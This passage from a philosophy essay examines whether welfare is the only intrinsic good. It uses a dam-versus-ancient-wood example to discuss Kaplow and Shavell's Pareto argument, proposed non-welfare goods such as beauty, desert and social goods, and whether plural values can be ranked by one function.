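Now take some good that everyone wants more of, and let $y_\varepsilon$ be the state $y$ with an extra amount $\varepsilon$ of it for each person. Kaplow and Shavell assume that $W$ is continuous in this good, so that a small enough addition changes the score by as little as one likes. For a small enough $\varepsilon$, the score of $y_\varepsilon$ is therefore still below the score of $x$. But everyone is better off in $y_\varepsilon$ than in $y$, and they were equally well off in $y$ and $x$. So

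$$u_i(y_\varepsilon) > u_i(x) \text{ for every person } i, \quad \text{but} \quad W(x) > W(y_\varepsilon),$$

and this violates the weak Pareto principle.

Suppose a society of two people adds up their utilities and then adds 5 points if the wood survives. With the wood, utilities of (10, 10) score 25. If the wood is lost but more electricity raises the utilities to (11, 11), the score falls to 22, although both people are better off. The conflict disappears only when each person gains more than 2.5 points. Similarly, if the wood is worth 5,100 points in total, the official who maximises the sum of welfare plus $kA$ will turn down a dam that gives each of the 10,200 people less than half a point. A smaller $k$ narrows the range of conflict but doesn't remove it.

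Kaplow and Shavell were mainly interested in legal principles. In *Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle* (2000), the good they consider is corrective justice, the principle that wrongdoers should compensate their victims. They imagine one regime that follows this principle and another that uses fines and social insurance instead, with everyone equally well off in both. If the second regime then becomes a penny per person cheaper to run, a believer in corrective justice will still choose the first, and everyone will be a penny worse off.

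They also have a simpler argument, which doesn't rely on continuity, for cases in which everyone is in the same position, such as drivers who are equally likely to cause or suffer an accident. Any rule that lowers total welfare in such a case lowers it for each driver by the same amount. So if fairness ever leads to a different choice from maximising welfare, every driver is worse off.

### Escaping through ties and vetoes

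The proof is valid, so a pluralist who wants to keep the Pareto principle has to give up one of the other assumptions. Denying that $W$ exists, on the grounds that some pairs of states may have no ranking, is not enough by itself. The argument works without any numbers as long as $x$ is better than $y$ and every state close enough to $y$.

The other option is to give up continuity. The official could rank states by total welfare and use the wood only to break exact ties. A state with the wood and utilities of (10, 10) would then rank above a state with the same utilities and no wood, but below one with utilities of (10.001, 10.001) and no wood. Chang (2000), in *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian*, gives a tie-breaker of this kind as a counterexample to the claim that every non-welfarist method violates the Pareto principle. He is right logically, but in a society of 10,200 people, two policies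 will almost never produce exactly the same total, so the wood would almost never count.

Kaplow and Shavell say they would not take such a notion of fairness seriously. They also point out that continuity is a weak requirement. If the official would trade the wood for welfare at any finite rate, even a trillion to one, the function is continuous and the proof applies. Anyone who rejects continuity to avoid the proof's conclusion has to let a billionth of a cent per person outweigh any amount of unfairness, or any number of ancient woods.

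Chang's main proposal gives fairness a larger role than that of a tie-breaker. He starts with a criterion that takes fairness into account, finds the feasible option it ranks highest, and gives every person a right to that option. People can waive this right only if they all prefer another option, so fairness can still determine the outcome whenever they disagree. If the official's criterion ranked keeping the valley first, a single descendant who would be worse off with the dam could insist on keeping the valley. If the dam benefited everyone, even slightly, it would jump ahead in the ranking. Chang accepts this discontinuity because it follows from giving one principle absolute priority over another.

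This works better for fairness than for the wood. A right to compensation belongs to a person, who can insist on it or waive it, and Chang says fairness should matter only where it protects someone willing to invoke it. But nobody holds the wood's value as a right. If the flood harmed no one and gave each person a penny, Chang's official would have to approve it, as a welfarist would. Under his proposal, the wood survives only if somebody has another reason to object.

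Chang also gives up what Kaplow and Shavell call independence, since his ranking of two options can depend on whether a third is feasible. Kaplow and Shavell illustrate the problem with Bill, a rich and unpleasant man. In regime A, Bill does very well and everyone else is close to starvation, but nobody's rights are violated. In regime B, Bill loses a cent through a trivial violation of one of his rights, and everyone else is much better off. In regime C, nobody's rights are violated, Bill loses a lot, and the others do better than in A but worse than in B. Everyone, including Bill, prefers B to C. On Kaplow and Shavell's reading, Chang must choose A if only A and B are available, because Bill can veto B, but must choose B if C is also available.

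Chang calls this a straw man, because no reasonable theory of fairness would give Bill a right to a regime in which others starve. That answers the example of Bill, but the moral ranking still depends on third options, which Chang accepts and defends. Whether a person agrees to waive a right can reasonably depend on what would happen otherwise, and he sees no reason for a moral ranking to ignore this.

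Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003) later raised a different objection in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*. They accepted the result for a single society with fixed utility functions. Social choice theorists, however, use "welfarism" to mean something stronger: that the same function of utilities applies whatever utility functions people have. Suppose one region gives the descendants' welfare double weight because their families arrived before the town existed, and another region weighs everybody equally. Within each region the official considers only welfare, but a historical fact has determined the weights.

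Kaplow and Shavell (2004), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, agreed but replied that this did not matter for their purpose. The principles they were attacking, such as that the punishment should fit the crime, are supposed to guide choices within one society, where the proof applies. The proof applies to the defender of the wood for the same reason. She wants the official to treat two states of this valley differently even if the 10,200 people fare equally well in both, and being free to use different weights in another valley does not help her.

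### What "utility" means in the proof

Neither exchange settles what the $u_i$ measure. Suppose first that they measure personal welfare. Then the weak Pareto principle implies that no gain for the wood could justify making everyone's life go slightly worse. A person who thinks the wood is good in itself has no reason to accept this. She thinks the loss of the wood matters apart from welfare, and she would expect it to make a difference when everyone gains a little welfare but the wood is lost. If Kaplow and Shavell use the principle against her, they assume most of what they want to prove.

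The proof still shows that if the defender of the wood gives it any real weight, she must sometimes be willing to make everyone worse off for it. But the proof guarantees a conflict only for small losses, and she decides how large a loss she would accept. Making everyone worse off sounds terrible because it suggests poverty or disease, yet many people would think a penny each a reasonable price for an ancient wood, even if they got nothing in return.

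Kaplow and Shavell have a better argument against fairness in particular. People seem to care about fairness out of concern for those who might be treated unfairly, and it is odd to express this concern through a policy that makes those same people worse off. The argument does not apply to the wood, because the person defending the wood never claimed to be protecting it for anyone's sake.

Kaplow and Shavell also try to explain why fairness appeals to people if it has no independent value. *Notes on Welfarist Versus Deontological Principles* (Kaplow and Shavell, 2004) lists this explanation as one of their three sets of arguments, along with the welfare losses that fairness principles cause and the lack of a satisfying rationale for them. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that rules of fairness often lead to good results, and that teaching them makes people less opportunistic. A welfarist could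 say something similar about old woods. People who believe that a wood is valuable in itself will protect it, and woods shelter animals and give pleasure to future generations, so the belief is useful whether or not it is true. This may be the most persuasive part of the welfarist case, because it doesn't use the Pareto principle. But a useful belief can also be true, and a similar story would explain why people value one another's welfare.

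Suppose instead that utility covers everything a person prefers, including what she wants for the sake of the wood or the dead. Kaplow and Shavell count a taste for fairness as part of a person's well-being. On this reading the Pareto principle is easier to accept, because anyone who cares enough about the wood can break the unanimity it requires. Chang notes that if one member of society always prefers the fair outcome, a fairness theory never conflicts with the Pareto principle. In the two-person society, the figures now stand for personal welfare. If either person prefers (10, 10) with the wood to (11, 11) without it, the second state is no longer preferred by everyone, and the proof gives no reason to flood the valley.

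If both people prefer to keep the wood even though it lowers their welfare, the Pareto principle favours keeping it. A welfarist who counts only personal welfare would have to overrule them, violating the principle that was supposed to support welfarism. Hockett (2007), in *The Impossibility of a Prescriptive Paretian*, goes further and argues that anyone who recommends a policy can always come into conflict with the Pareto principle, because in recommending it they put their own principles above any preferences inconsistent with them.

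On this wider reading, the wood counts only through people's preferences. If all 10,200 people became indifferent to it, it would have no value, whatever it was like. A pluralist could accept unanimity as a rule for governments, on the ground that officials should not overrule everybody, and still think that everybody could be wrong about the wood.

### Unanimity for the wrong reasons

Sen attacked both readings with examples about people. In one, which Chang recounts, a rich person loses some welfare and a poor person gains more. In the first version, the government taxes the rich person and gives the money to the poor one. In the second, it lets the poor person torture the rich one for pleasure, and each ends up with the same welfare as under the tax. A welfarist has to call these outcomes equally good. R. M. Hare, a utilitarian, dismissed examples like this as too fantastic to test a moral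 theory. Still, the example makes it harder to treat Pareto indifference as obvious. If the tax is better than the torture, it is presumably still better when the torture comes with an extra penny for each of them, and by Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning that judgement violates the weak Pareto principle.

Sen's other example, from 1970, concerns unanimous preferences. A prudish man and a lewd man have one copy of a book that the prude thinks indecent. The prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man most wants the prude to have to read it, and would rather read it himself than see it go unread.

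If people may decide what they themselves read, then nobody reading is better than the prude reading, since the prude doesn't want to, and the lewd man reading is better still, since he does. But both men prefer the prude reading to the lewd man reading, so the Pareto principle ranks the prude reading higher, which makes the ranking circular. Sen concluded that someone who gives people even this much liberty cannot also accept the Pareto principle as a universal rule. Chang replies that the two men could make a deal in which the prude waives his right not to read. That gives them what they both prefer, but their agreement rests on what each wants the other to read. Unanimity shows less about what is good as "utility" includes more preferences of this kind.

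People can also agree because they have conflicting beliefs about the facts, which Philippe Mongin called "spurious unanimity". Suppose that if the reservoir fills, the dam raises the town's welfare by 3 points and lowers the descendants' by 5, because the water covers the graves. If the river runs low, the town loses 5 points because the dam is useless, and the descendants gain 3 from the new road to the burial ground. The townspeople are 90 per cent sure that the reservoir will fill, and the descendants are 90 per cent sure that it won't. Each group expects to gain 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 5 = 2.2 points, so everyone votes for the dam. But total welfare falls by 2 points in either case. The townspeople have reason to support the dam only if the chance of a full reservoir is above 62.5 per cent, and the descendants only if it is below 37.5 per cent, so no single estimate could justify both votes.

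Greaves reports a similar objection that Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont made to Pareto principles for prospects. They argued that people are sovereign over their tastes, but that their factual beliefs do not deserve the same deference. The objection matters for extending Harsanyi's theorem from known probabilities to people's own estimates. It doesn't affect Kaplow and Shavell's proof, because they compare complete descriptions of the world, which already include the level of the river. But an official who has only the votes on the dam would have to ask the voters for their reasons to learn that they disagree about the river.

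## Candidates for intrinsic goods other than welfare

Kaplow and Shavell's proof shows that valuing something besides welfare can mean favouring a policy that makes everyone worse off, but it doesn't settle whether anything else is worth valuing. Philosophers who argue that something else is usually describe two states in which each person is equally well off and ask whether one state is still better. This works only if the description holds welfare fixed, and several of the best-known examples don't.

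### Beauty that nobody sees

The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought nobody would consider it rational to aim at natural beauty "apart from any possible contemplation of it by human beings". He knew that artists often work without thinking about their audience. But he believed that once people saw the alternatives clearly, they would agree that beauty is worth pursuing only as far as it contributes to happiness or to the excellence of human lives.

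In Chapter III of *Principia Ethica*, Moore (1903) quotes this passage and replies with two imaginary worlds. One contains everything you most admire, such as mountains, rivers and sunsets, arranged as beautifully as possible. The other is a heap of filth. No human being could live in either world or see it. Moore thinks it would still be better if the beautiful world existed, and that if we could do nothing better, it would be our duty to bring it about.

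Moore compares a beautiful world with an ugly one. If neither contains animals, there is no welfare in either, so a welfarist has to call them equally good. Moore needs only this case to refute Sidgwick. He adds that beauty must then also contribute something to worlds with people in them, but this step is less secure, because someone might think that beauty matters by itself only when there is nothing else to care about.

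The best welfarist answer is that nobody can compare a beautiful world and an ugly one as unseen, which is what Moore asks, because picturing the beautiful world is a way of looking at it. Moore even tells his readers to build one world from what they admire and the other from what disgusts them. Later in the book he defines a beautiful thing as one that it is good in itself to contemplate with admiration, so it is odd that its value should remain when nobody can contemplate it. This doesn't prove Moore wrong, since people can picture an empty room and still judge correctly that it is empty, but it is a reason to distrust the strength of the preference for the beautiful world.

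Moore himself came to doubt the example, as the passages collected in *The Last Man* (Lamb 2018) show. In 1903 he already called the value of unseen beauty so small as to be negligible. By 1912 it seemed to him that nothing could be an intrinsic good without some feeling and some other form of consciousness, and in 1942 he wrote that no state of affairs could be good unless somebody was having an experience. Even in the original passage, he says that we must not pursue beauty for its own sake while some greater good is equally attainable. An official who followed that advice would treat the wood's beauty as little more than a tie-breaker.

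### The last man

In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley imagined the last person alive after the collapse of the world system. This man destroys every animal and plant he can. Routley thought the man was acting wrongly, even if he killed them painlessly and nobody would be left to miss them.

Lamb explains that Routley was arguing against the liberal principle that people may do as they wish if they don't harm others or do themselves irreparable harm. The principle permits what the last man does, so if his acts are wrong, the principle is false. This conclusion is about how people may act, and Routley's original paper does not claim that living things have intrinsic value. Anyone who uses the example against welfarism also has to claim that the acts are wrong because of the value of what the man destroys.

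Routley's last man example does not hold welfare fixed. The animals would have gone on living, so a welfarist who counts animals can say that the last man deprives them of their futures, even if he kills them painlessly. To avoid this objection, we can suppose that the animals have already died and he burns only an old woodland. But if plants have welfare, as Crisp allows, burning the woodland could also reduce welfare, and the example would need him to smash a cave full of crystals instead. Many people will find the act less shocking with each change.

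Readers may also be judging the man's character. Someone who burns a wood for no reason is callous, whatever the wood is worth. Routley's second example avoids this problem. Radiation has made a large final generation sterile, and its members kill the wild animals, farm all the arable land and replace the remaining forests with quarries and plantations, perhaps just to meet their reasonable needs. J. Baird Callicott, an early commentator, retold the story with bitterness as the motive, but Lamb points out that this defeats the example's purpose.

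According to Lamb, the second example also lets us weigh the value of nature against benefits to people, which Moore's worlds do not. But this makes Routley's verdict harder to accept, because anyone who condemns these last people has to say they should have accepted poorer lives to leave behind forests nobody would ever see.

Don Mannison, another early critic, asked what anyone could say to people who did not share Routley's reaction. He thought that nothing has value in a world without valuers. In *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism*, Routley and Routley object to making human-centred views of value true by definition. They argue that ordinary usage does not restrict the word "value" in this way, so the restriction is a substantive claim that needs an argument. They are right about this, but each side is still left with its own intuition. Stanley Benn tried a version with paintings,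 in which everyone is certain to die next Christmas Day. He thought anyone who cared about art would regret it more if some great works were destroyed at the same time. Lamb doubts that many people share this intuition.

### Virtue and desert

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), W. D. Ross imagined two worlds with equal amounts of pleasure, one full of virtuous people and the other full of vicious ones. He expected nearly everyone to prefer the virtuous world. He then imagined two worlds with the same totals of virtue, vice, pleasure and pain. In one, the virtuous are happy and the vicious miserable, and in the other it is the reverse. He expected nearly everyone to prefer the first of these, where people get what they deserve.

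The first comparison holds pleasure fixed, but not necessarily welfare. An objective-list theorist can say that being honest and kind is part of what makes a life go well, so people in the virtuous world are better off. A hedonist can't say this, but can doubt that readers really imagine the pleasures as equal, since cruelty normally makes people miserable.

Desert is much harder to include in welfare. Suppose virtue is worth 5 points to the person who has it, and there are two people, one virtuous and one vicious. One of them gets 10 points of pleasure and the other gets 2.

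| Who gets more pleasure | Virtuous person's welfare | Vicious person's welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The virtuous person | 15 | 2 | 17 |
| The vicious person | 7 | 10 | 17 |

A utilitarian ranks these outcomes equally. A welfarist who judges by the worst-off person prefers the second, which Ross thought worse. An objective-list theorist could get Ross's ranking by claiming that the same pleasure benefits a virtuous person more. But people who object when the wicked prosper usually accept that prosperity is good for the wicked, and object for that reason. A welfarist therefore has to deny that desert matters in itself.

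### Knowledge and contact with reality

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick gave three reasons for refusing to plug into the experience machine. People want to actually do things, to be a certain kind of person, and to be in contact with a reality that human beings did not make. The example compares two lives that feel the same from the inside, only one of which is real. A hedonist has to say that they go equally well. If the real life goes better, hedonism is false, and so is every other theory on which welfare depends only on a person's mental states.

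The machine does not test the other two families of theories in this way. A woman who wants to write a novel does not get what she wants if she only has the experience of writing one. A preference theorist can therefore say that her life on the machine is worse, even though she never finds out. An objective-list theorist can say that she lacks achievement, knowledge and real friends. The two theories differ over someone who wants nothing except pleasant experiences. The preference theory implies that this person loses nothing, but the list theorist thinks they are still missing something. Both theories count anything missing from life on the machine as a loss of welfare, so the machine does not reveal a good other than welfare.

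Refusing to plug in doesn't conclusively refute hedonism either, because people can want things that are not for their own good. A father might refuse because his children need him, although Nozick tried to exclude this by letting everyone else plug in too. People may also be attached to the life they already have. Felipe De Brigard (2010) reversed the question by telling students they were already connected to a machine and asking whether they wanted to leave. When he told them nothing about their real lives, roughly half chose to stay. This suggests that reluctance to give up a familiar life explains some of the usual refusals, though many students still cared enough about reality to leave.

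Ross also compared a third pair of worlds, equal in virtue, pleasure and desert, but with people in one understanding the universe far better. An objective-list theorist can agree with Ross that this world is better, because understanding is good for the people who have it. It is difficult to devise a case showing that knowledge is good apart from its benefit to the person who has it, since knowledge always belongs to somebody.

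### Irreducibly social goods

In "Irreducibly Social Goods", the philosopher Charles Taylor argued from what certain goods consist of rather than from imaginary worlds. In the teaching notes *Charles Taylor, Philosophical Arguments*, Rothfork connects the essay's closing criticism of "welfarism" with government help for the poor. The criticism makes better sense if "welfarism" means what Sen meant by it, because Taylor's question is whether all goods are ultimately goods of individuals.

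Taylor accepts that some goods are public only because of how people get them. Nobody can clean the air for one resident of a town without cleaning it for the neighbours, but the benefit is still each person breathing more easily. Keba (2010) explains in *Charles Taylor and the Possibility of Individualism about Identity* that Taylor thinks language and culture are different. He borrows Ferdinand de Saussure's distinction between particular acts of speech and the language as a system. People keep a language going by speaking it, but each remark has a meaning only because the system is already there.

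Suppose the descendants in the valley have a custom of frank equality. At their yearly gathering, the poorest of them can tell the richest that he is talking nonsense, and both understand this as a sign of respect. One person can't have this custom alone, because saying the same thing to a stranger in the town would only be rude.

Taylor's argument can be set out as follows:

1. Some acts and relationships are good, such as speaking frankly as equals.
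2. They are the acts and relationships they are only because people share a background of meanings.
3. This background is not a collection of facts about individuals taken one at a time.
4. The background does not merely cause the good, as if something else could have caused it instead. The good could not exist without it.
5. If a good depends on its background in this way, the background is also good for its own sake.
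6. So some goods belong to a society, and anyone who describes them as a sum of individual benefits misdescribes them.

The first three premises are plausible. Two people who each privately regard the other as an equal are not yet on frank terms, because each must also know that the other sees things the same way. Hoipkemier (2018) makes a related distinction between friendship, where people value the relationship itself, and cooperation over roads or rubbish collection, where each person has a private goal. Cross (2024), in *Social Aesthetic Goods and Aesthetic Alienation*, gives the example of Sacred Harp singing, in which the singers aim to create something beautiful together.

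Taylor supports the fourth premise by contrasting culture with an ordinary cause. Neolithic villagers had too few workers to build pyramids, but one can imagine a way around that shortage, whereas people cannot follow a shared custom unless there is one.

The fifth premise is false as it stands. Forgiveness requires a wrong to forgive because of what forgiveness is, not because wrongs cause it, yet nobody concludes that wrongs are good for their own sake. Keba separately objects that the background extends beyond culture. Some cultures treat death as a release and others as a defeat, but they are all interpreting the fact that people die. If culture is valuable because human agency depends on it, natural facts such as mortality should be valuable for the same reason, so Keba thinks Taylor's decision to stop at culture is arbitrary.

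Taylor could avoid both objections by saying that the shared understanding is part of the good itself. Frank equality is how these people relate to one another, so if it is good, something collective is good. Chandran Kukathas would reply that a thing can be valuable only if it is, at some point, valuable to someone for what it gives them. Keba thinks this reply doesn't address Taylor's claim, because Taylor agrees that goods are good for individuals but denies that anyone could understand the value of some of them by studying individuals in isolation.

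If Keba's reading is right, however, Taylor has not refuted welfarism. The formula $f(u_1, \ldots, u_n)$ places no limit on where welfare comes from. The official can compare the valley with and without the custom, and each descendant's $u_i$ can depend on what all the others know, say and expect. Even a duet, which takes two singers, may matter only for what it adds to the lives of the singers and their listeners.

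Taylor would need a case like Moore's to show that the custom matters apart from welfare. Suppose the dam scatters the descendants, and their grandchildren grow up with the town's language and manners. Their lives are different, but go exactly as well as they would have in the valley. Has anything good been lost? Rothfork reports that Taylor denies that the same goods could come about by other means. Taylor may be right about this custom, but other goods could make the grandchildren's lives go equally well. Anyone who still thinks the custom's disappearance is a loss has to rely on an intuition like that of the defender of the wood.

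Deneulin and Townsend make the stronger claim that the good life is found in the lives of communities as well as those of individuals. This would be enough for Taylor's argument, but they would have to explain how a community's life could go worse when none of its members' lives did.

Taylor's argument is a stronger objection to ways of measuring welfare. It makes little sense for the official to ask each descendant what speaking frankly is worth to her, as if she could buy it separately. The problem extends beyond economists who rely on preferences. Sen's capability approach judges states of affairs by what people are able to do and be, and Gore (1997), in *Irreducibly social goods and the informational basis of Amartya Sen's capability approach*, argues that it too relies exclusively on properties of individuals.

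### Explaining the intuitions away

Many welfarists respond to these examples with a debunking argument, as Kaplow and Shavell did to fairness. A debunking argument explains why people have an intuition without assuming that it is true. If people would have had the intuition even if it were false, it is poor evidence. Disgust at filth protects people from disease, so they may feel it about Moore's second world even though there is nobody there to infect. People who liked trees and water may have settled where they could find food. Anger at successful cheats discourages cheating. Such explanations are often speculative, but the ones about disgust and cheating are quite plausible.

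Debunking is less of a threat to Taylor's first premises, because they describe how customs and languages work. The table compares debunking with two other replies. One is that people imagine observers or useful effects that the example excludes. The other is that the supposed extra good is already part of welfare on an objective-list theory.

| Candidate | Imagined observers or effects | Objective list | Debunking |
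|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen beauty | Weakened | Survives | Weakened |
| Nature | Weakened | Survives, unless plants have welfare | Weakened |
| Virtue | Weakened | Absorbed | Weakened |
| Desert | Survives | Survives | Badly weakened |
| Knowledge and contact with reality | Weakened | Absorbed | Partly survives |
| Shared language and frank equality | Survives | Absorbed, if the loss must make someone worse off | Mostly survives |

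Desert survives the first reply because of cases like Temkin's afterlife, where it is too late to encourage anyone to behave well.

Debunking arguments can also undermine welfarism itself, since natural selection would explain the belief that welfare matters as well. Sharon Street (2006) argued that if value is independent of our attitudes, evolution has influenced our beliefs about value so thoroughly that all of them are in doubt. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer replied that the argument doesn't undermine some of these beliefs, especially the belief that everyone's good matters equally, since evolution would have favoured partiality towards relatives.

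If they are right, and someone in pain also knows directly that the pain is bad, this would show that welfare counts, but not that it is the only intrinsic good. A welfarist who dismisses every intuition about woods and desert still needs a reason to believe that. One possible reason is simplicity, since it seems sensible not to believe in more basic goods than we need, but this doesn't settle whether we need any besides welfare, which is the point in dispute.

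## Whether plural goods can be ranked by one function

Suppose the defender of the wood is right that it is good apart from anybody's welfare. The official then has at least two basic goods to weigh, but a single function can include both. The objective $\sum_i u_i + kA$ already has one term for welfare and one for woodland, and the official could add a third for the graves. One can use such a function without believing that welfare and woodland are amounts of the same thing.

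Pluralists often reply that their goods are incommensurable. The term comes from geometry, and Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability*, recount how the Pythagoreans found that no ratio of whole numbers matches the ratio of a square's side to its diagonal. But the diagonal is still longer than the side, so things can lack a common measure in this sense and still be ranked. Incommensurability threatens a single function only in the stronger sense that neither of two options is better and they are not equally good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, plural values do not entail this stronger incommensurability. A monist might even accept it, as the philosopher Ruth Chang notes, because a single value could vary in quality as well as quantity, as Mill thought pleasure did.

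### What a single function requires

If a ranking of a finite list of options is transitive and complete (it ranks every pair), a function $V$ can represent it. No function can represent a ranking that fails either condition, because the order of numbers is both transitive and complete.

When options vary continuously, as amounts of woodland and welfare do, a ranking that gives one good strict priority over another may be impossible to represent with a single function. In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu proved that a complete and transitive ranking of such combinations can be represented by a continuous function if the ranking is itself continuous. A ranking is continuous if, whenever options getting closer and closer to $x$ are all at least as good as $y$, $x$ is also at least as good as $y$, and the same holds for "at most as good".

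Suppose the official gives woodland strict priority, so that any extra area outweighs any amount of welfare, and welfare matters only when the areas are equal. Philosophers call this a lexical ranking, because dictionaries order words in the same way, by the first letter and then the second. No function represents it. If $V$ did, then for every area $a$ it would give a higher number to a welfare total of 1 than to a total of 0, and some fraction $q_a$ would lie between the two numbers:

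$$V(a, 0) < q_a < V(a, 1).$$

For any larger area $b$, the official prefers $b$ with no welfare to $a$ with a welfare total of 1, so $V(b,0) > V(a,1)$. The gap for $b$ therefore lies entirely above the gap for $a$, and $q_b$ differs from $q_a$. Each area would thus need its own fraction. But all the fractions fit in a single numbered list, and Georg Cantor proved that no such list can contain all the real numbers in an interval. There are more areas than fractions, so $V$ doesn't exist.

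A function can represent some strict priorities. If the only question is whether one wood survives, the official can rescale total welfare to lie between 0 and 1 and add 1 if the wood survives. No function can represent the reverse priority, in which welfare comes first and the wood only breaks ties, because there are too many possible welfare totals. James Griffin described a milder priority, in which enough of one good outranks any amount of another. A function can represent this by letting the second good's contribution approach an upper limit.

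This limits what a numerical function can represent more than it limits the official, who can compare the areas first and then, if the areas are equal, the welfare totals. A lexical ranking is complete, so it yields a recommendation in every case. The difficulty is greater if some pairs of options have no ranking at all.

### Small improvements

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz imagined someone who could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better than the other. If they were exactly equally good, a slightly higher salary would make the legal career better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to. Raz concluded that the two careers are incommensurable.

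The argument has three premises about options $x$, $y$ and $x^+$:

1. Neither $x$ nor $y$ is better than the other.
2. $x^+$ is better than $x$.
3. $x^+$ is not better than $y$.

If $x$ and $y$ were equally good, anything better than $x$ would be better than $y$, which contradicts the third premise. So they are not equally good either.

Raleigh objects in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* that someone who is sure that every pair has a ranking can infer from the first premise that $x$ and $y$ are equally good, and then reject the assumption that whatever is better than one of two equally good things is better than the other. Raleigh is right that the three premises don't determine which assumption to give up. This makes little difference for the official, because a numerical ranking satisfies both assumptions, so anyone who wants a single function has to deny one of the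 premises.

Suppose engineers score four designs for the dam on power and on how much of the wood each would spare. The official multiplies the power score by a weight $w$ and the wood score by $1 - w$, and thinks any $w$ from 0.3 to 0.7 is admissible.

| Design | Power | Wood | Total at $w = 0.3$ | Total at $w = 0.5$ | Total at $w = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
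| A+ | 6.2 | 2 | 3.26 | 4.1 | 4.94 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 3.7 |

B beats A below a weight of 0.5, and A beats B above it. A+ beats A at every weight, as it should if a design is better overall whenever it is better in one respect and no worse in any other. Hedden and Muñoz, in *Dimensions of value*, defend this principle against recent counterexamples. But A+ beats B only above a weight of about 0.484, so the improvement has moved the crossing point without removing it. A would need a power score above 10 to beat B at every weight.

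### What "neither is better" might mean

One explanation is that there is a correct weight, perhaps 0.41, and the official doesn't know it. This explains why a small improvement doesn't settle the choice, since someone unsure which of two parcels is heavier will still be unsure after adding a coin to one. Donald Regan held that a rational person in Raz's situation should say only that she is uncertain which career is better. But we can weigh the parcels, whereas the official already has every score, and it is hard to say what further discovery would reveal the correct weight. Andersson and Herlitz think that in such cases neither more study nor expert advice would help.

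John Broome thinks plural goods are hard to rank because "better" is vague. "Bald" has borderline cases, and counting hairs doesn't resolve them. Similarly, "better" may be too imprecise to determine whether A is better than B, and each admissible weight is one way of making it precise. Broome calls this "soft" incommensurateness in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, and reserves "hard" for cases that don't come from vagueness.

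Broome originally argued that vagueness leaves no room for the hard kind, using a "collapsing principle", which says that if $y$ is not more F than $x$, and it is not determinately false that $x$ is more F than $y$, then $x$ is more F than $y$. *The case for comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl 2022) gives a counterexample. A sculptor is soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, and it is borderline whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The original bronze is not heavier than the statue, and it is not determinately false that the statue is heavier, so by the principle the statue is heavier. By the same reasoning, the original bronze and the crown together are heavier than the statue. The statue would then have to contain some of the crown but not all of it, which is absurd. Broome now gives two arguments for the vagueness view and calls neither conclusive. Elson's *Incommensurability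 as Vagueness* defends the view without the principle, arguing that the view explains most of what is puzzling about these cases.

Ruth Chang thinks two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equal. She calls this fourth relation being "on a par". Her example is whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. She imagines a row of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. Chang thinks one small step can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so she works back up the row and concludes that Michelangelo is comparable with Mozart too.

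In the dam example, B beats a design that scores 4.2 for power and 2 for the wood, whatever the weights. If that design's power score rises to 4.3, B no longer wins at every weight. Chang would say that a tenth of a point can't make two comparable designs incomparable, so B and the improved design are on a par. This argument resembles the puzzle about the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to make the difference. Reasoning of that kind goes wrong somewhere, so it is a doubtful basis for a new relation.

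Raz takes the simplest view, that A and B cannot be compared. Constantinescu (2011) explains in *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy* that, on this view, it is determinately false that A is better, that B is better, or that they are equal. Raz also argues for incomparability from people's refusal to trade friendship for money, but the small-improvement argument does not depend on this.

The range of weights is compatible with more than one of these views, so we can't use the table to decide which is right. For Broome, each weight is one way of making a vague word precise. Wlodek Rabinowicz holds that one option is better than another when everyone is rationally required to prefer it, and that two options are on a par when people may reasonably prefer either. On his view, each weight could describe one permissible set of preferences.

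### Whether comparatives allow gaps

Dorr and colleagues argue that the words "better" and "more" rule out incommensurability. If Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, it seems to follow that Kyle's is better, which would not follow if the papers could be incommensurable. The same inference works for "healthier", "more beautifully" and even made-up adjectives, so it seems to be part of the logic of comparison.

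Their other argument uses what they call Strong Monotonicity, the principle that if $x$ is good and $y$ is not, then $x$ is better than $y$. Suppose two clarinet careers differ by $10 in salary, and neither is better or worse than a certain legal career. By the principle, the legal career is good if and only if each clarinet career is, so either all three are good or none is. But if Raz is right about one such trio, there should be others all the way down the salary scale, each overlapping with the next. Then either every career would be good or none would, which is absurd.

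Someone who believes in gaps could say that the chain breaks between good careers and the rest. But "very good" and "extremely good" obey similar principles, so the chain would have to break in many places, and nothing about the careers explains why it would.

Suppose the official calls a dam design good only if its total is at least 4 at every admissible weight. A design scoring 4 for power and 4 for the wood is then good, but one scoring 8 and 2 isn't, because its total is 3.8 when power has a weight of 0.3. At a weight of 0.7 the second design totals 6.2, so the good design isn't better overall, contrary to Strong Monotonicity. If each weight is instead a way of making both "good" and "better" precise, then at each weight every good design is better than every design that isn't good, and Strong Monotonicity holds. Dorr and colleagues therefore treat the apparent gaps as vagueness. They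 compare saying that two options are unequal but neither is better to saying that a man is neither bald nor not bald.

*In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson, 2024) replies to the arguments from Strong Monotonicity and defends the possibility of gaps. Dorr and colleagues accept that, even if they are right about "better", people can coin technical terms with a different logic. "Beats at every admissible weight" is such a term. It leaves A and B unranked by definition, and the official can use it without settling what "better" means. Vagueness wouldn't supply the missing number either, because it would only mean that one of A and B is at least as good as the other, with no determinate answer as to which.

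### Sets of functions

In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann studied rankings of lotteries that need not be complete. He showed that, under certain conditions, a single function can still give a higher expected value to the better of any two ranked lotteries. But one cannot recover the original ranking from this function. For example, fixing the weight at 0.4 correctly places A+ above A, but it also places B above A, which the official never did.

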